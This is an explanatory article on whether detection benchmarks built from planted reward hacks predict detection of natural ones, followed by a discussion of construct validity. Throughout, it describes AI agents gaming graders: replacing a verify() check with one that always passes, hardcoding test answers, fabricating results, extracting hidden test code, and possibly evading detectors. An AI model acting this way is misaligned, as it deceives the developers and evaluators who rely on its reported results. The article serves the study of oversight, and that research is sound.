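# Do scores on synthetic reward-hacking benchmarks predict detection of real reward hacking?

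## What is a detection benchmark score supposed to tell us?

In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score by exploiting how a grader computes it, instead of doing the task the designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries many actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in November 2025 that developers of large language models had begun to encounter the problem as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. Many researchers also use the term when a finished model games an evaluation.

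Countdown-Code, a small programming environment, offers a simple case of reward hacking. Its problems come from the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. An agent, meaning a language model that can issue commands and edit files, has access to one file for its solution and another containing the test, a function named verify(). *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent, instead of working out the arithmetic, replaces verify() with a check that always passes. The test then reports success even though the problem is unsolved.

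These two agents have the same final score but different trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a run: the instructions, the agent's reasoning where it is visible, its commands and their outputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, write it as τ = (s₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_T, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state with its instructions, and each later step adds a piece of reasoning r, a command a and an observation o. A verifier computes the reward from the final state of the environment alone, so an earned run and a hacked run can get the same score. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "surface pass" for any run that gets full credit, regardless of how the agent got it.

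A detector is any system that reads a trajectory and reports whether, or where, it contains a hack. Many papers call it a monitor, and in recent work it is usually another language model prompted for the task. A detector may have to read a lot of text to find a small hack. In HackBench, the set of hacked research trajectories that Li and colleagues assembled, the median trajectory has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands that belong to the hack is one.

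To measure a detector, researchers need a set of agent trajectories with ground-truth labels established independently of that detector. The benchmark score measures how well the detector's output agrees with those labels. Ordinary agent runs rarely have such labels, so benchmark makers mostly write, insert or provoke the hacks themselves. They also have to decide what counts as a hack. NIST's standard is the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule; other groups word their definitions differently.

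### Measuring the agent and measuring the detector

Much of the work published as "reward hacking benchmarks" measures how often a model hacks rather than testing detectors. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put programming problems from an existing collection in an environment where an agent can easily hardcode the test cases or edit the testing files. They counted how often agents did so, and saw explicit hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to embed known loopholes in many kinds of environment, so that a deterministic check can register each time a model uses one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, keeps a similar count in its CheatBench, where the cheating probability ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is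 tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

A detection benchmark tests how well a system can find hacks in the record of an agent's finished work. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian generated TRACE, a dataset of synthetic coding trajectories, and examined how well language models find the hacks in it. Quan and colleagues combined parts of eleven public datasets, including TRACE, and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. HackBench is also a detection benchmark, but its task is harder because the detector has to name the exact commands that make up the hack.

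People confuse hacking rates with detection scores partly because counting hacks requires detecting them. Gabor and colleagues used three methods: unit tests that the agent never saw, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. They compared these with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. That comparison is a small detection study within a benchmark that measures hacking rates. But an 11% cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show whether the model would notice another agent's cheating.

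### The measures

Most detectors return a number, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Quan and colleagues asked each model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a text contained reward hacking, and set the threshold at 50. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of hacked trajectories that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean trajectories that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither means much without the other.

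AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random hacked trajectory than to a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold, so it can hide a badly placed one. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six detectors in RH-Detect, reached an AUROC of 0.817, well above chance, but its suspicion scores were generally high, and at the common threshold it flagged 35.3% of the clean examples. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.962 and 0.960, but Qwen raised false alarms on 3.5% of clean examples and Gemini on 2.2%. Quan and colleagues warn that an AUROC computed over several datasets at once can be higher because the detector ranks easy hacks from one dataset above easy clean runs from another.

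Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that really contain a hack. For anyone who has to act on the flags it may be the most important figure of all, and it is the one that travels worst, because it depends on prevalence, the share of all trajectories in a population that contain a hack. If p stands for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, then

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

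Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, and reads 10,000 transcripts.

| Prevalence | Hacked transcripts | Hacks flagged | Clean transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,250 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 2% | 200 | 170 | 490 | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 495 | 15% |

The detector is the same in every row. A flag from it multiplies the odds that a transcript is hacked by 17, the ratio of its 85% true positive rate to its 5% false positive rate. Where half the transcripts are hacked, even odds become 17 to 1, which is 94% precision. Where 2% are hacked, odds of 1 to 49 become 17 to 49, and roughly three flags in four are false alarms. To reach 94% precision at that prevalence, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Because of these false alarms, a team that used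 the share of flagged transcripts as its hacking rate would report 6.6% when the true rate is 2%.

Benchmarks tend to fall near the top of that table. Quan and colleagues matched hacked and clean examples in similar numbers within each category of behaviour, which is sensible for comparing detectors but doesn't reflect most deployments. If 2% of transcripts contained a hack, Gemini's precision would be below 49% with its false positive rate of 2.2%, and GPT-5 Nano's precision would be below 6%, even if both models caught every hack.

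How common hacks are in practice depends on the model, the task and the instructions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The detector from the table would have a precision of about 12% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher. These rates come from test scenarios and may differ in ordinary work. Li and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely hacked when the task explicitly forbade it. No detection benchmark can supply the prevalence of hacking where a detector will be used, so whoever deploys the detector has to estimate it from another source.

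The meaning of precision also depends on what is counted. Li and colleagues count commands, so precision is the share of the commands a detector names within one hacked trajectory that belong to the hack. They combine precision with recall into F₁, the harmonic mean of the two, and the best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. All 169 trajectories in HackBench contain a hack, so this result gives no false positive rate for clean runs and cannot be meaningfully compared with an AUROC from RH-Detect.

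### When the labels move the result

Wrong labels affect more than the evaluation of detectors, because evaluators also use such labels when they measure what models can do. The clearest case so far concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that the evaluation organisation METR tested before its release. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR estimates this from the model's successes and failures on tasks with known human completion times. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100, which take humans from a few minutes to a whole day.

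METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated in the same agent set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

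METR's standard method marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong model. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR called none of the figures robust. It based its view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

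All these figures depend on METR having found the cheating. A hack that its checks missed would count as an honest success under every treatment and make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high. A false alarm would count honest work as a failure under the standard method and lower that estimate. METR wrote that the measurement depended heavily on its "detection and treatment of cheating attempts". Readers can see the effect of the treatment because METR published the alternatives, but they can't see the effect of detection errors without knowing the detector's true and false positive rates on runs like these. METR also said that future models might show fewer undesirable tendencies because they had learned to evade detection. Without a known true positive rate, nobody could distinguish that from a real improvement.

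### The step from planted hacks to natural ones

The runs that METR had to judge contained natural hacks, which arise in ordinary training, evaluation or use without anyone telling the model to hack or tempting it to. Published detection scores rest largely on synthetic hacks, which a dataset's makers wrote, injected or told a model to produce, and elicited hacks, which a model chose by itself in an environment built to tempt it. Li and colleagues looked for natural hacks to include in HackBench, but found it impractical to collect enough of them across a broad range of types. HackBench contains 41 natural cases and 128 synthetic ones.

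A laboratory that picks a detector for its benchmark score makes two inferences. It infers from the detector's success on planted hacks that the detector has a general ability to recognise reward hacking, and from this ability that it will do well on hacks nobody planted. The first inference fails if the detector relied on some trace of how the makers assembled the data. Quan and colleagues concede that they cannot fully exclude "stylistic cues unrelated to hacking" in their own benchmark. The second inference can fail even when the ability is real, if the hacks that occur in practice are of kinds the benchmark lacks, or lie deeper in longer transcripts. Quan and colleagues also consider a strong result on one dataset to be limited evidence that the same detector will transfer to an unseen source.

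The inference from benchmark scores to performance on natural data has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the rates carry over, so a detector that catches 85% of planted hacks and flags 5% of clean runs will show roughly those rates on natural data, and a user who knows the prevalence of hacking can calculate precision. In the weaker version, only the ranking carries over, so the detector that does best on the benchmark will also do best in practice, though its rates may differ. The weaker version is enough for choosing between two detectors, but an evaluator needs the stronger one to correct a hacking rate or say how many hacks were missed.

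## How are synthetic reward-hacking benchmarks made, and what do their labels rest on?

Benchmark makers can get labelled hacks by asking a language model to write a whole transcript around a hack, editing a hack into the record of a real run, putting an agent where cheating is easy and observing what it does, or planting a loophole that software can monitor. These methods differ in who or what decides that a transcript contains a hack. Each method's labels are correct only if some assumption holds, and a detector's score depends on the same assumption.

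### Writing whole transcripts

TRACE began with a list of 54 types of hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* groups them into four categories: exploiting the tests, degrading the solution, taking answers from the context, and manipulating the environment the code runs in. Some are plain cheating, such as replacing a meaningful check with one that always passes, while others are closer to bad style, such as padding documentation or adding blank lines to inflate a line count.

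TRACE used Claude Opus 4.5, running inside the coding tool Claude Code, to write its hacked transcripts. For each one, the model received the name and description of a type of hack and was asked for a complete conversation between a user and a coding assistant. It searched the web for one or two real incidents, invented a project, and wrote the user's requests, the assistant's replies and commands, and the output those commands would have produced. Its instructions called for a hack that the assistant chose without being asked, that a careful reader could find, and that the assistant didn't seem to see as a problem.

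The benign transcripts came from a separate prompt that included a category of hack for context and instructions to work thoroughly, test properly, report honestly and take no shortcuts. After review, TRACE had 268 hacked and 249 benign transcripts, averaging about 26 messages each.

The label is therefore set before the transcript is written. It is correct if the model followed the prompt, and human reviewers can only confirm or reject it. The benign label is also narrower than it seems. TRACE's benign transcripts were meant to take some effort to recognise as benign, but the prompt specified exemplary work, and plenty of honest work is sloppy. A detector that only learned to tell diligent assistants from careless ones could do well on TRACE and then flag many honest but careless runs elsewhere.

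Automatic validators then checked each transcript for realism and for how detectable the hack was, and TRACE used the results to choose which transcripts people would review. Human reviewers may never have seen hacks that were too well hidden for the validators to detect.

Three full-stack software engineers independently reviewed the transcripts, recording whether each contained a hack, the type of hack, how realistic the transcript was and how hard the hack was to find. Their agreement on whether there was a hack was 0.776 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If hacked and benign transcripts were about equally common, the engineers agreed on roughly 89% of them. They accepted about 81% of the transcripts, and rejections were more common in subjective categories, such as needlessly complex code. TRACE excludes the rejected transcripts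 and those with high disagreement. Excluding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline cases that a detector would face in ordinary use.

TRACE's realism rating was 2.961 out of 3, an average of four judgements: whether a real agent could behave this way, whether the events are believable, whether the conversation develops naturally, and whether the hack is suitably subtle. The engineers knew from their instructions that the transcripts were synthetic. Their rating shows that experienced programmers found little that was implausible, but it doesn't show whether they could have told the transcripts from real ones. Testing that would have required mixing in real transcripts and asking the engineers to pick out the synthetic ones.

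### What TRACE's "detection rate" measures

The best detector on TRACE, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of all hacks that the model detected, but the methods section defines the detection rate as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 for recognising hacked transcripts and the F1 for recognising clean ones.

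Very different detectors can get the same macro F1. The table shows scores for hypothetical detectors on TRACE's 268 hacked and 249 benign transcripts.

| Imaginary detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 35% | 0% | 63% |
| Even-handed | 63% | 37% | 63% |
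| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 63% |

The last three detectors would perform very differently in use. If 2% of transcripts contain a hack, every flag from the cautious detector would be right, compared with about one in thirty flags from the even-handed one. A user can't tell from the macro F1 alone which of the three GPT-5.2 resembles.

GPT-5.2 scored 45% on single transcripts, lower than a coin flip would score, but this doesn't necessarily mean it judged them worse than chance. A detector that never raises a false alarm and catches one hack in eight also scores 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this, with perfect precision and very low recall, even though it had written the transcripts.

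The improvement from showing detectors transcripts in groups is harder to interpret, because the experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations. The TRACE paper attributes the improvement to detectors being able to contrast hacked conduct with honest conduct when they see up to ten transcripts together. But the hacked and benign transcripts also came from two different prompts, and any difference in style that the prompts left behind would be easier to notice in a group than in a single transcript.

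Detectors did worst where the labels are easiest to dispute. TRACE also scored how well a detector's description of a hack matched the hack's true type. These scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for hacks such as altering tests, but from 0 to 0.4 for style manipulation, information leakage and tool abuse. A review of the missed hacks found that detectors often dismissed poor code as an engineering deficiency, or accepted it because the user in the transcript had. TRACE counts both as errors, but some engineers would agree with the detector about bloated code, so part of the shortfall may be disagreement over what a hack is. Detectors were also inconsistent across repeated runs, in which the same model's answers agreed on 57.1% of runtime manipulation cases and 70% of style manipulation cases.

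### Editing a hack into a real run

To make HackBench, Li and colleagues first had two models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, carry out real machine-learning research tasks using only a terminal. The 13 tasks in the benchmark include training a language model on a fixed compute budget and improving the recognition of Persian and Bengali text in images.

To make a synthetic case, they took one of these trajectories and picked one of eight types of hack, which include fabricating results, adding held-out test data to the training set, and changing the grader so that it keeps only the best of several runs. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out the hack, then rewrote the later outputs that the hack would have changed. For example, a forged results file would appear when the agent next listed the directory. GLM-5.2 left the agent's original commands and all unrelated outputs unchanged.

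Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, checked whether the inserted commands amounted to reward hacking and whether the later outputs were consistent with them. Human annotators settled the cases where the models disagreed. The position of each hack is certain because Li and colleagues know which commands they added. Where the two models agreed, the classification of those commands as hacks rests mainly on the models' judgement.

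The labels also assume that the rest of the trajectory is honest. If the agent had already cheated on its own, a detector that correctly flagged that hack would be marked as giving a false positive, which would lower its measured precision. This is probably uncommon, since agents in the preliminary experiments rarely hacked when the task forbade it, but it is hard to rule out in transcripts with hundreds of commands.

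Injecting a hack leaves the agent's later commands unchanged, so an agent that appears to have just forged a perfect score goes on tuning its model. A real agent might instead stop working, build on the forged result or hide what it had done. This mismatch could make an injected hack easier to find because it doesn't fit its surroundings, or harder to find because the traces that usually follow a real hack are missing. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing injected hacks with natural ones of the same type.

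Some of HackBench's tasks also lack a working reward. Li and colleagues define reward hacking as obtaining reward by subverting the measurement, but in the task where a weak model's labels train a stronger one, the software around the task returned a reward of zero whatever the agent did. In four others, the reward was a placeholder that depended on changes to the task's files, while separate scripts handled the research metrics. A hack label in these tasks means the agent tried to cheat on the stated research goal, whether or not it gained any reward. That is a reasonable meaning, and arguably the one a developer cares about, but a detector that looked for a rise in the reward would find nothing.

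Other labels depend on expert knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues list exploits such as stopping a language model's training as soon as it reaches the perplexity at which the reward stops rising, and presenting this as an efficient use of compute, or having a simulated robot stand still to collect a bonus for not falling. Whether such behaviour is a hack depends on what the task's designers wanted. Li and colleagues recount that when METR saw agents use similar shortcuts in a competition to train a small language model quickly, it needed the competition's human maintainer to distinguish them from legitimate improvements.

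The best detector, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 69.68, an average recall of 72.64 and the average F1 of 64.88 reported earlier. Li and colleagues calculate these figures for each trajectory and then average them. The median trajectory has only one hacked command, so a detector's F1 on a single trajectory is often either high or zero. When there is one hacked command, the detector scores 100 if it flags only that command, 67 if it also flags one innocent command, and 0 if it misses the hacked command.

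Separate scores for HackBench's 41 natural and 128 synthetic cases would give direct evidence on whether a detector's performance on planted hacks predicts its performance on natural ones. Li and colleagues don't report separate scores in their main results or in the appendices on HackBench. The overall score could hide a large difference. For example, Claude Opus 5 could have reached its overall F1 of 64.88 by scoring 72 on the synthetic cases and about 43 on the natural ones. Li and colleagues have released the trajectories, so other researchers could run the comparison.

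The unedited originals of the 128 synthetic cases could also supply the clean runs that HackBench lacks. They would make good controls. Each would match its hacked version in task, agent, length and style, and differ only in the inserted commands and the repaired outputs. TRACE has no such pairs, because its hacked and benign transcripts come from different prompts and describe different scenarios.

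### Tempting a model to hack

When a hack is written or injected, no agent has chosen it in pursuit of a reward. To elicit hacks, an experimenter has to make cheating attractive and then recognise it when it happens.

ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, labels hacks without needing a person or model to read the transcripts. As Gabor and colleagues describe it, the benchmark takes programming problems from two existing collections, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and alters the tests so that they are wrong or contradict each other. An agent that follows the task can't pass these tests, so any run that passes them all must contain a hack.

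Gabor and colleagues raise two objections to ImpossibleBench's labels. First, many of the recorded hacks correct the faulty test. The instructions forbade changing the tests, so these edits count as hacks under the experiment's rules, but a programmer might welcome them. Second, the labels count only hacks that succeed. In their own benchmark, EvilGenie, some of Claude Code's attempts to hardcode answers covered so few cases that the program failed even the tests the agent could see. ImpossibleBench's rule would have labeled those runs free of hacking.

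Most problems in EvilGenie have an honest solution. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave the agent a folder of four files it could read and edit: the problem statement, a solution template, test cases and the script that runs them. Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

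The agents hacked these nine problems far more often than the rest. Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine but in only one of the other 145, and Claude Code did so in three of the nine and three of the 145. An experimenter who wants many elicited hacks will therefore tend to choose problems that an agent can hardly pass honestly. A detector would then be tested mostly on hacks by agents with no good alternative, which may look different from hacks by an agent that could have passed honestly but took a shortcut.

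Each of Gabor and colleagues' three automatic methods made its own kind of error. One method held back up to 30% of the tests and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the 14 runs it flagged, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions that worked only for some inputs, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another method flagged any change to the test files. It flagged several runs in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script, but the deletions came after a correct solution had passed, so Gabor and colleagues called them misaligned behaviour and not reward hacking.

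The third method, a language model as judge, worked best. On 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 as judge raised three false alarms and missed two of 12 confirmed hacks. Four of these five errors were on ambiguous problems. The miss rate was 17%, but with so few hacks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%. People reviewed 27 cases, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them. Apart from spot checks, Gabor and colleagues assumed that unflagged runs were clean, so the 12 don't include any hack that every method missed.

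The measured rate of hacking depended more on the definition of a hack than on the judge's errors. Claude Code produced heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. For example, a program might solve small inputs by brute force and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Gabor and colleagues didn't count this as reward hacking, since it could be an honest best effort. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Code's runs as hacks under this strict definition, and 25.3% when it included heuristic solutions.

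Pressure is another way to tempt a model. Gabor and colleagues mention the Reward Hacking Benchmark, in which agents under pressure hack performance-optimisation problems. Kunvar Thaman described it in a July 2025 blog post but had not released its code or data when Gabor and colleagues wrote, so they could not examine its labels.

### Loopholes that software can watch

An experimenter can avoid judging transcripts by planting a loophole and recording every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship. A wrapper around each game gives the agent a mock file system, with commands for listing, reading and writing files, and plants one or more hacks in it. Each hack has a rule h(obs, a), which equals 1 if the agent's action a after observation obs triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. A game counts as hacked if any rule equals 1 at any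 step.

There are four kinds of planted hack. The agent can read a hidden file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's source code, read its opponent's instructions, or write text that the game then shows to the opponent. The labels come from deterministic rules, so anyone who runs them on the same game record will get the same labels.

The labels are only as accurate as the rules that assign them, though. Any reading of the hidden solution file counts as a hack, so an agent that opens every file it finds gets the same label as one that went looking for the answer. An agent that cheats in a way the designers didn't foresee is labeled as not hacking. In either case, a detector that disagrees with the label may be right.

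In these games, twelve models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of trajectories on average and edited the opponent's prompt in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of trajectories, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the solution in 56.3%. Test data made from these games would therefore contain quite different hacks depending on which model played them.

The experimenters could also make hacking more common by making the games harder, for most models and games, and less common by forbidding it in the prompt, though it never disappeared. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. A detector can use this repetition as evidence, but it is absent when a single hack is inserted into an honest run.

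Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment described earlier, identifies hacks by comparing two rewards instead of using a list of forbidden actions. A run earns the proxy reward if verify(), which the agent can rewrite, accepts the answer, and the true reward if the arithmetic reaches the target. A run that earns only the proxy reward contains a hack, even if the experimenter didn't foresee the method.

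This works because software can easily check the arithmetic. Most programming work has no second, trustworthy reward, and if it did, developers would train on it. The comparison would also miss an agent that tampered with verify() but still solved the puzzle. Gabor and colleagues found a similar case in which Gemini changed the test script and removed its time limit, then submitted a correct program. They labelled it a hack because Gemini had changed the test.

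### What makers gain and lose by planting hacks

Planting hacks lets benchmark makers include types that rarely occur naturally. The natural hacks in Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments covered only a few types, such as fabricated results and hand-picked random seeds, whereas TRACE has examples from across its whole list of types. Makers can also put the same hack early or late in a transcript, or in a short or long transcript, and measure how a detector's performance changes. This is rarely possible with natural hacks, because hack type, position and transcript length all vary together.

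Labels are also more certain, but only under each benchmark's own definition of reward hacking, and these definitions conflict. TRACE counts a program as hacked if it implements only the parts that the tests exercise. Gabor and colleagues would probably class many such programs as heuristic solutions, which they treat as separate from reward hacking. A detector that followed one definition perfectly could therefore score lower on the other benchmark.

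Makers of synthetic benchmarks give up information about how often hacks occur in practice and which types are common. Nearly half of TRACE is benign because its makers generated it that way. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the settings, and the largest group, at 10.9%, concerns connected devices and embedded systems. A detector's average score weights each type of hack by how many examples the makers produced, so a detector that is excellent at hacks that are common in practice and poor at rare ones could look mediocre.

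Synthetic benchmarks can also lose the agent's real reasoning. In a natural hack, the text before the decisive command may show the agent failing at the task, noticing a weakness in the grader and convincing itself to exploit it. In TRACE, a model instructed to be subtle wrote that text, and in HackBench's synthetic cases, most of the surrounding text comes from an agent that wasn't cheating. Elicited hacks keep the agent's reasoning, so they are the closest of the planted hacks to natural ones. But they cover fewer types of hack, and unless the environment labels them automatically, someone still has to read the transcripts to decide which ones contain hacks.

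## What is construct validity, and what would an argument for it contain?

TRACE and HackBench rest on different assumptions and partly conflicting definitions of reward hacking, so a good score on either could mean several things. Psychologists face the same difficulty with tests of intelligence or anxiety, because they can't observe either directly. The joint testing standards of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and describes a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for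 claims about the phenomenon it targets.

A detector measures transcripts by giving each a suspicion score, and a benchmark measures detectors. Construct validity here concerns the benchmark. The detectors are the test-takers, the transcripts are the test items, and the construct is the ability to recognise reward hacking.

### A network of expected relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test when there is no adequate criterion to compare it with. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just that correlation and a description of the study. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead.

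More results can decide whether the scores measure anxiety or ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only anxiety accounts for this whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A construct is admissible only if some of those laws involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against it.

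A network for reward-hack detection would include testable predictions. If someone deletes only the hack from a transcript, the detector should stop flagging it. Detectors that do well on one benchmark should do well on another that uses the same definition. Benchmark scores should have little relation to how often a detector flags clumsy but honest code, just as the anxiety scores had little relation to social class.

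When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl say that the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly. Suppose detectors' rankings on TRACE and HackBench turned out to be unrelated. One or both benchmarks might not measure the ability to recognise reward hacking. The comparison could also be unfair, because TRACE scores whole transcripts and HackBench scores individual commands. Or spotting a rigged unit test and spotting a forged research result could be separate abilities, in which case the construct would need to be split. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a construct in this way, but require them to test the revised theory on new data, so that it isn't just fitted to the old results.

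They also explain how a test can become better than the standard that first supported it. People judged heat by touch, and they first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with touch. They came to trust it over touch because it was more consistent and physicists developed a theory that explained its readings. A reward-hack detector first checked against human labels may likewise become more accurate than those labels. When a detector disagrees with three software engineers, the engineers may be wrong, but a developer would need independent evidence to conclude that, such as the result of rerunning the agent's code.

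Building such a network takes a lot of work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed the recommendation to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### One judgement, and two ways to go wrong

Textbooks once divided validity into types, and a tester could choose whichever was convenient. In 1995 Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated a view he had developed in 1989, that validity is a single overall judgement of how well the evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. He lists six aspects to consider:

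- content, or whether the items represent the whole domain;
- substance, or whether test-takers really use the mental processes that the theory supposes;
- structure, or whether the scoring rule fits what is known about the construct;
- generalisability across tasks, groups and settings;
- external relations with other measures and with outcomes;
- consequences of using the test.

The structure of a detection benchmark's score is easy to overlook. Messick points out that an ordinary total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Averaging over all hacks, whatever their type, has the same effect. A detector that catches every edited test file but no fabricated results could outscore one that catches most of both, and a laboratory worried about fabrication would choose the wrong detector.

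Messick names two main threats to construct validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it should measure. TRACE covers software work and HackBench covers machine-learning research, so neither supports conclusions about agents that book travel or handle insurance claims. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also depend on something other than what the test should measure. This can make items too easy, as when a question's wording gives away the answer, or too hard, as when pupils who know the history do badly on a history exam because they read slowly.

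A detection benchmark can have both kinds of irrelevant variance. Any difference in style left by TRACE's two prompts would make its items too easy. A strict answer format can make items too hard, because a detector that finds the hack but returns the command number in the wrong format may get no credit. One benchmark can have both faults and also be too narrow, and the errors may partly cancel in the average score.

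People can disagree over what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers adopted as a goal. Transcript length raises the same problem for detectors. A model may recognise any hack in a two-page extract but lose track in a transcript of a million characters. Whether that counts as failing to recognise reward hacking depends on whether its user will give it extracts or whole transcripts.

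### Does the ability exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this framework. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Correlations may be a clue that both conditions hold, but they don't make a test valid. The paper therefore argues that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

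A detection benchmark may fail the existence condition. Detecting hacks may draw on several skills, such as noticing an edited file, checking a reported number against a log, and knowing enough about a research task to see that a result is implausibly good. If these skills vary independently across detectors, no single attribute corresponds to the overall score. The score could still be a useful summary, like a pupil's average mark across subjects, but it wouldn't measure an ability in Borsboom and colleagues' sense.

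Researchers can study the causal condition by experiment, which is easier with detectors than with people because a detector can be rerun with no memory of the earlier transcript. They can delete the hack from a transcript, or keep the hack and rewrite everything around it in another style, and then run the same detector again. If the score changes with the style instead of the hack, the benchmark isn't measuring hack detection, however well its results correlate with other benchmarks.

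Part of the dispute is over what "validity" means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* separates a factual meaning, whether a test measures what it purports to measure, from an evaluative meaning, whether an interpretation of its scores is justifiable. Borsboom and colleagues use the factual meaning, which makes validity a property of the test. Messick uses the evaluative meaning and denies that validity is a property of the test as such. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", so the same test can support one inference and not another.

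The difference matters when a benchmark is useful but nobody knows why. Its makers could defend a limited use of it under the evaluative meaning by stating the evidence and its limits, but under the factual meaning they would still have to explain how the ability to detect hacks produces the scores. For a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a detector, the evaluative meaning is the better starting point, because the decision depends on particular inferences from the scores. But the experiments that Borsboom and colleagues call for provide some of the best evidence for those inferences.

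### The argument begins with a definition

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, made validation a two-step procedure. The person proposing to use a score first writes out the claims that lead from a test-taker's answers to the intended conclusion, then checks whether each is plausible. Messick describes an early application to a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, in which the argument had seven assumptions. Kane groups the inferences under scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. His approach relies less on theory than a nomological network does, and it suits detection benchmarks because an evaluator can see which inference lacks support.

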